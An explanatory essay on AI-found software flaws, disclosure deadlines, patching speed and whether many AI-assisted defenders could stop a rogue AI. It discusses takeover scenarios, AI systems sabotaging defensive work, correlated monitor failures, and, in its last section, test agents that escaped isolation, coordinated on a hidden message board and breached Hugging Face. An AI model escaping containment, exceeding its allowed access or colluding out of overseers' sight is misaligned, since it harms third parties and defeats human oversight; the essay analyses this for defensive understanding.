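CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own software between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from 33 organizations and that defenders had released over 9,300 patches. The share of flaws repaired could be higher than the 7% these figures suggest because, as Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*,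 fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

### Doubts about the count

The security expert Bruce Schneier distrusted the figures from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, thought there was "something fishy about the data," and objected to Anthropic asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

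Schneier was right that outsiders couldn't check the claims in June. But overworked volunteers would explain the small number of patches without anything suspicious, and his post offered no evidence that other models were as good. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, then the details once the flaw's disclosure period ends, so anyone can check that the details haven't changed. The fingerprints make it harder to invent findings afterward, but they don't show that the undisclosed flaws are serious.

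VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher count. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 on its dashboard. That gap needs an explanation, but VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them.

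Other people seem to have found some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck noticed several that maintainers seemed to have already patched, including one in the encryption software OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates aren't evidence about outsiders.

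### WordPress in July

Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used a commercial AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find a way to take over websites that run on WordPress, a widely used publishing program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the work took just over ten hours and about $25 of computing. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such an exploit.

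Kues reported the flaws, and WordPress released a patch on 17 July 2026 and, unusually, forced affected sites to update automatically. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probes at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt at an attack thirteen minutes later. Over the next two days, researchers reverse-engineered the patch, and working exploits began to circulate. Kues waited until 20 July to publish his full explanation, but the delay gave site owners at most an extra day or two.

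Wordfence sells a firewall for WordPress sites. Its paying customers got protection against the attack on the day of the patch, while users of the free version got it on 16 August. A site on the free version that didn't update therefore had neither defense for 30 days.

The damage is harder to establish because Wordfence reported attempts, not successful break-ins, and thought some of the early traffic might have come from researchers. The forced updates probably prevented many break-ins, but a count of attempts can't show how many.

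### PHP in October

Information about flaws in PHP, which tens of millions of web applications use, got out before the patch. The two firms that had found the same flaws both belonged to an AI security consortium led by OpenAI, according to the Hindustan Times.

PHP released its patch on 21 October, after giving 18 hours' notice so that organizations could prepare to install it. Governments advised them to disconnect affected systems in the meantime, and several government websites in Europe went offline. More than 12 hours before the patch was due, someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack, and others used AI to work out from it how to exploit the flaws. A security company then published its own fix six hours before PHP's, which gave attackers another clue.

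The Costa Rica News reports that a cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. If so, someone was trying to use them while defenders were still preparing to announce them. The article doesn't name the provider, and the attempt could have been one of the finders testing the flaws. But since two teams had already found them, it would not be surprising if an attacker had too. After the patch came out, new exploits appeared within hours and attacks increased.

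The advance notice still had some value. Organizations that took their systems offline lost service for a day but couldn't be attacked through these flaws. Without notice, they would have learned about the flaws at the same time as any attacker watching for the patch.

### Exploitation times and patching times

These two cases fit a longer trend toward faster exploitation. According to The Costa Rica News, the 2026 edition of *M-Trends*, a yearly report from Google's security company Mandiant, estimates that the average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven days in 2025. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives nearly the same figures, possibly from the same data. It also found that the median time organizations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. In the breaches it studied, attackers most often got in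 by exploiting a vulnerability.

Accounts of the Mandiant figure disagree. A reader's comment on Schneier's post *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) puts it at minus seven days, which would mean that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. Zero-days can produce a negative figure, and in that case installing patches faster would address only part of the problem.

A simple calculation shows what a slow installation costs. Suppose that the share of computers without a patch halves every H days after its release:

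Share still unprotected after t days = 2^(−t/H)

| Days since the patch | H = 43 days | H = 7 days | H = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 7 | 89% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 62% | 5% | About 0% |

If attackers need a week to build an exploit, 89% of computers are still vulnerable by then at the median patching speed Verizon reported. If half of the remaining users update each day, fewer than 1% are still vulnerable. But attackers targeting WordPress needed only hours, and at the faster patching rate about 71% of computers are still vulnerable after twelve hours.

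The figures for attackers and defenders are not directly comparable. Mandiant's average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities it examined in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, which Todd says is roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. By November, attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. These rates may be low partly because of patching and because some attacks go unnoticed, but they also suggest that attackers don't need most of the flaws that AI finds.

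### Staged disclosure

People who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish it after a fixed period, so that the maker has time to write a patch but also a reason to hurry. Anthropic will shorten these periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Old period | New period |
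|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Involving an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same flaws. At the rate RAND's researchers estimated in 2017, about 5.7% a year, outsiders had a 1.4% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days, so waiting added little risk. If AI has raised that chance to 50%, cutting the wait to 30 days reduces the chance to about 21%.

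A shorter deadline helps only if the patch is ready in time. Anthropic already has serious reports that are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it has given the maintainers 30 more days. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress and sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic also promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

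Publishing technical details sooner puts slow users at greater risk. In the calculation with H = 43, 48% of computers are still unprotected 45 days after a patch, compared with 62% after 30 days. But withholding details protects these users less than it used to, since the WordPress exploits appeared within two days. Schneier quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that AI agents could locate a flaw if he knew only "roughly what it was about." He could have exploited it well before the public patch.

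If a rumor is enough, the safest course is to tell as few people as possible and release the patch quickly. That conflicts with giving many organizations advance notice, as the PHP leak showed. In June, about 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched a shared response team called Akrites to coordinate disclosure for critical open-source projects, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The team could reduce the number of separate groups that handle each secret, though any of its members could leak it. Since 11 September, European law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours.

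### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the longest delay. When WordPress forced its update, site owners no longer had to read the news, judge the danger and find time to act. This advantage is lost when software can't update itself. In the same week as the PHP leak, eight dangerously weak encryption keys became public. The Hindustan Times reports that major browsers keep their lists of revoked keys up to date, but that many Linux systems need someone to install an update.

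Faster updating also leaves less time to catch a bad patch. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed how much damage one faulty update can do, and an attacker who took over an update system could reach every computer that installs its updates. Software makers can reduce the risk by updating a small share of computers first, although the rest then remain exposed for longer. For a flaw that attackers can exploit within hours, a firewall that blocks the attack may protect a system until someone has tested the patch, as Wordfence's did for its paying customers.

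### Restricted access to models

Restricting access to strong models slows attackers' search for flaws, while the other measures shorten the time they have to exploit them. Anthropic has gradually widened access to what its models find. In May it let partners share findings outside the program (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without using the model directly (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*).

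In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access for organizations and researchers it has vetted. Todd reports that when Anthropic tested these levels on simulated attacks, its safeguards stopped the publicly available model at the first prompt every time and stopped the version for defensive work in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the version for authorized attack testing, which completed 34 of 50 attacks, as many as a model with no safeguards, so at that level Anthropic depends on choosing the right users and monitoring them.

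Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only until other models catch up. Kues found the WordPress flaws with a model that OpenAI sold to ordinary subscribers, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Restrictions also exclude some defenders. Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, publicly asked for access to Glasswing because small projects didn't have it.

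### A temporary danger or a lasting gap

Anthropic expects the present danger to pass. It describes an "interim period" in which AI finds old flaws faster than people can patch them, after which developers will catch most flaws before releasing their software. Whether the danger passes depends partly on whether the flaws run out, and the evidence on that is mixed. It also depends on how quickly users install the patches they still need.

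Suppose a company runs ten programs, and each needs four serious patches a year. Attackers can exploit each flaw seven days after the patch is released, but the company takes 43 days to install it. Each program is then exposed for 36 days per patch, or 144 days a year if these periods don't overlap. If the programs' exposed periods are independent of each other, the chance that at least one program is exposed on a given day is 1 − (1 − 144/365)^10, or about 99%.

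If better searching before release cut serious patches to one a year per program, the chance would still be 65%. If the company still needed four but installed each within seven days, the chance would be zero. So slow organizations could still face the gap after software improves, and fast ones could close it before then.

A company's exposure is much less serious if attackers exploit few of its flaws. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.3%, attackers would exploit one of the company's 40 flaws about every two years, and they might use it only against other organizations. The lasting gap is dangerous mainly if AI makes exploits so cheap that attackers use a much larger share of flaws and can try them on many more organizations. The $25 spent on WordPress suggests that the cost is falling quickly, but the counts of exploited flaws don't yet show an increase in the share that attackers use.

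Anthropic's hopeful account fits browsers and online services best, because their makers can find flaws and install repairs themselves. It fits open-source projects less well as long as reports arrive seven times as fast as patches. Verizon's figures describe 2025, before Glasswing began, so they can't show whether organizations have since sped up.

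## One rogue against many AI-assisted defenders

Even if organizations install patches slowly, nearly all of them would oppose a rogue. Together they own most of the world's money, laboratories and computing power. They can plan in the open and call the police, while a rogue has to hide and may have to do everything itself. Some technologists conclude that AI will make rogues easier to stop, as long as most AI systems work for people who want to stop them.

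Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with *Time* that if someone builds a badly behaved AI system, smarter and better ones will take it down, as police and armies do with people. The comparison works for criminals who offend repeatedly. But police usually arrive after a crime, and if a rogue could do irreparable harm in one attempt, defenders would have to stop it before that attempt succeeded.

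### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worked out the argument in more detail in his essay "My techno-optimism" (reported in Fortune, 2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted nearly all technology to advance faster, while Buterin wanted to speed up the kinds that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software. Part of his reasoning was that a society that is hard to attack has less need for a powerful ruler to keep it safe.

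Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this idea to a widely discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI system that already controls much of the economy releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, waits until almost everyone carries them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI system enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest system can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

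By his rough estimate, cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediately telling people they are infected by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would not grow.

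This assumes that every measure works everywhere. Suppose instead that each one covers only half of the occasions on which people could infect each other, independently of the other two:

Share of transmission left = (1/2 + 1/8) × (1/2 + 1/6) × (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.35

The reduction is then about 3-fold instead of 18-fold, so each measles patient would still infect four to six others. The measures help most when nearly everyone has them.

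Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he argues that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI system that already has a strong position to lose. That seems right for the system in the scenario, which could wait. The same risk would not deter a terrorist who is content to kill a million people, or an AI system that expects its makers to shut it down anyway.

He also says his defenses work only if local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, the AI can't disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking them, and it doesn't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

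### The second-strongest AI system

Buterin's argument depends on the defenders' AI being nearly as good as the rogue's. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he explained that if all AI systems improve at the same steady exponential rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, but if the rate itself increases, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If the defenders are six months behind and AI systems double in ability every four months, the rogue's AI is always about 2.8 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lag makes the rogue's AI 64 times as capable.

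Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI system could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack, but thought that a six-month lag would probably be too long. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one of them had an AI system that really shared human aims. He considered this unlikely, because making a system safe takes time that a company in a race doesn't have.

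Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought six months would matter little because a takeover and the broad physical defenses against it would both take years. The long build times protect the defenders if the attacker needs factories and robots, but hurt them if it needs only a pathogen, because they would have to equip millions of buildings while the attacker needs one laboratory.

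*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short essay that its author describes as not well argued, proposes a stricter requirement. It argues that a defending AI needs at least all the abilities of the AI it defends against, because attackers and defenders both have to understand the system they are fighting over. If that is true, weak AI can't protect anyone from strong AI. The essay allows an exception for measures that work against a whole category of attack without anyone identifying each one. An air filter, for example, can stop a virus designed by a very capable AI. Most of what Buterin recommends for disease falls under this exception. Defending against persuasion probably doesn't, so he wants people to have AI advisers nearly as capable as the systems trying to manipulate them.

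The defenders' AI systems also have to be on the defenders' side. Abram Demski objected in the same discussion that in the AI 2027 scenario all the best systems are allied with each other, so the defensive technology would come from the systems it was supposed to stop, and they could deliberately do the work badly. As a check, Davidson suggested that human experts separately list their fifty best ideas for defense and compare them with the AI's list. An important idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a gap meant, since organizations often neglect good ideas without any bad intent.

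Several hostile AI systems might also cooperate and divide the gains, as Lukas Finnveden pointed out. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems with no more than human ability could still come to outnumber people and control more resources. In that case, "one rogue against many defenders" would describe only the start of the conflict.

### The domain where defense is weakest

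Even if defenders are ahead in most fields, a rogue can choose a field where they are behind. In *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, grants that most people who find software flaws want to fix them. But it argues that an attacker needs only one flaw, that patching is slow, and that viruses spread faster than vaccines.

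A rogue with a 20% chance of success through disease and a 1% chance through hacking, persuasion or weapons would choose disease, just as an intruder would take the one weak route among ten.

But some attacks have to succeed in several fields. An AI system that wants to release a pathogen also has to obtain money and materials and get someone to do the laboratory work. If it has a 50% chance of stealing the money unnoticed and a 40% chance of finding a willing helper, a plan that would otherwise have a 20% chance of success has only a 4% chance. Bank security and wary laboratory suppliers then help to prevent an epidemic. A rogue who is already a trained biologist with a laboratory skips these steps, so the original argument still holds for him.

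Some AI-safety writers have rated the balance field by field. They typically judge that biology strongly favors attackers, that computer security favors them moderately and that the effect on persuasion is unclear. These ratings are guesses. Lohn found it difficult to define a single balance even for computer security alone, and the ratings have the same problem. They also measure different things in different fields. Biology may favor the attacker in the sense that infecting people takes fewer resources than protecting them, but an epidemic that kills many people does not by itself put the attacker in control of anything. If winning in a single field is enough, the argument from the weakest domain is close to true by definition. Most of the disagreement is about which fields, if any, would be enough.

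Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, gave another reason for pessimism in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* The owners of a well-behaved AI system have to obey the law, may need other people's permission, and may not trust the system enough to let it act freely. Japan's approval process for disabling foreign servers is a mild example of such a constraint. A runaway system can steal computers and money and accept any amount of damage. Law-abiding defenders can hire people, buy chips openly and ask governments for help, but these advantages take effect more slowly than theft.

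Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about what defenders should do where protection is weak. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt every wolf, because a universal surveillance system could fall into the hands of the AI it was meant to catch. Kokotajlo answers that societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armor all day. Catching attackers works when defenders can find them before they act or when one attack does limited harm, but both conditions may fail for a pathogen that spreads around the world.

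### Who holds the initiative

A rogue has the advantage of surprise, and because the defenders are separate, a method that one company has discovered can still surprise others until someone warns them. Planning in the open spreads these warnings faster, but it also lets the rogue read the plans. Defenders can surprise the rogue too, with decoys and unannounced monitoring, which work best against an intruder that has to explore.

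The rogue also chooses where to attack, and it can pick a target that is useful only as a base. An AI system that needs computers to run on can take them from whoever protects them least, then use them to attack something better defended.

Control of timing is less one-sided. A person planning an attack can wait for years if nobody suspects him, but an AI system whose makers replace their models every few months may have to act while its odds are poor or lose the chance. Delay also generally helps the defenders, who can use the time to install filters and rewrite old software. Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

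Terrain is the advantage Clausewitz gave the defender that carries over best to computer networks, because the defenders build the networks and can rearrange them. But an AI system that turns against its own developer starts inside the developer's network, like a garrison that changes sides. The support of the population also favors the defenders as long as the rogue needs human helpers, since any of them may inform on it. That advantage shrinks if the rogue can use copies of itself instead, or can persuade people to help without knowing what they are helping.

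Clausewitz also expected an invader to weaken as its supply line lengthened. A rogue AI depends on supplies too, since it needs chips, electricity and someone's account to run on. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems, so a few companies and governments could cut off a very large system if they knew which machines it was using. A small system that can run on ordinary computers would be harder to cut off.

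A released pathogen has no supply line. It gets stronger as it spreads, until it runs out of people to infect or meets measures that cut new infections below one per patient. Defenders can't retreat into the interior and wait for it to exhaust itself without accepting most of the harm they wanted to prevent, and counterattacking the person who released it wouldn't help. So the largest strategic advantage Clausewitz attributes to defenders is missing in the case where a single successful attack would do the most damage.

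### What numbers buy

Many defenders can search for flaws and share warnings, and one detection can ruin an attack method for every attacker. But defenders may not invest enough in this work. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, asked why nobody had built, before the problem appeared, an AI system to talk people out of delusions that AI systems had encouraged. This is only one example, and the product has few obvious buyers, but it illustrates how protection tends to come after harm.

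Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe the same habit among companies. They argue that the usual debate about AI and computer security fits a few technology companies that will spend heavily on new defenses. Most companies are what they call "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, have few security staff and increase their spending only after an attack. In a British government survey they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year.

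These companies have mostly been safe because skilled attackers are scarcer than vulnerable targets, and a target has to be worth the attacker's time. Suppose breaking into a small company takes $5,000 of expert work and brings in $1,000 on average. The attack loses money, so criminals have little reason to try it. If AI does the work for $50, attacking the same company becomes profitable, even though its defenses are no weaker. Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so catching up with today's best practice won't be enough.

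Their argument is mainly about criminals. A rogue seeking a catastrophe gains little from a small company's bank account, but it could use thousands of such companies for money, computing power, or places to hide. Better defense at the leading companies would do little to stop that. But several of the measures that Murphy and Stone find missing are cheap, and companies may adopt them once attacks become more frequent.

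Having many defenders also helps less if they all rely on the same AI. Suppose 100 companies each use a monitoring system with a 20% chance of missing a particular attack. The chance that every system misses it is practically zero if they fail independently, but 20% if all the companies use the same model. Using five different models would cut it to 0.03%, but only if their failures are unrelated. If every current model misses the same 5% of attacks, at least those 5% will get past all the companies, however many models they use. Demski raised this possibility when he noted that AI companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

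A shared model can also become unavailable to all its users at once. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Any defender that relied on them for its security lost them without warning.

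### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet.

The agents acted against their makers' wishes, but they were not rogue in the full sense, because they were looking for the answers to the test and nothing suggests that they were trying to do harm. Both companies have published unusually detailed accounts of what they noticed and when. The dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI released in August.

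| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal server and shuts the server down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
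| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. This resembles Betts's account of surprise attacks, in which the warnings arrive but nobody responds in time. Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. When the company shut down the server in July, its incident-response leaders didn't understand that the agents had been using it to communicate.

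The same thing happened between the two companies, which could not pool their warnings until they knew the warnings concerned the same attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had records of the attackers and Hugging Face had records of the attack, but three more days passed before anyone connected the two investigations.

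Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern the model picked out revealed the break-in. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that would usually have taken people days.

The company's AI helped less in stopping the attack. Over a weekend, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* dates their last recovered action to the afternoon of Monday, 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion that week, so it probably noticed near the end or afterward. It has since changed its alarms so that a serious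 one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the delay was partly in getting someone to look.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. That is harder for a trailing-edge organization than for a company whose business is hosting AI models.

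The attacker was actually many agents. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the same unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July. They shared tools and stolen credentials, so each agent could use what the others had found, as defenders also hope to do. At least one agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and did not join in, but this didn't stop the others.

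A single company noticed the attack, worked out what had happened and expelled the intruders, but the agents had already taken private data and credentials. It is hard to infer from either fact how defenders would fare against a hostile rogue. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A rogue bent on destruction could have done much more damage in two and a half days. One preparing for a later attack might have hidden more carefully, and might not have needed thousands of actions that a monitoring system could pick out.

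The attackers were also running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. That would not be possible with a rogue running on stolen machines. Even so, OpenAI had trouble finding every copy. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior. That may be true, but the incident didn't test it, because those safeguards were off. Woodward and Rogoyski think that saying the agents went rogue distracts from the decision to run without the safeguards and from the weak isolation of the test. They see the breach mainly as evidence about how a company contained its own software.

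Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, and OpenAI had reasons to present its response well. The outside investigators had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they spent six days on site and that OpenAI could redact their report, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One of them, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed, so the breach can't show how often AI-assisted defenders would catch an attacker like this one.
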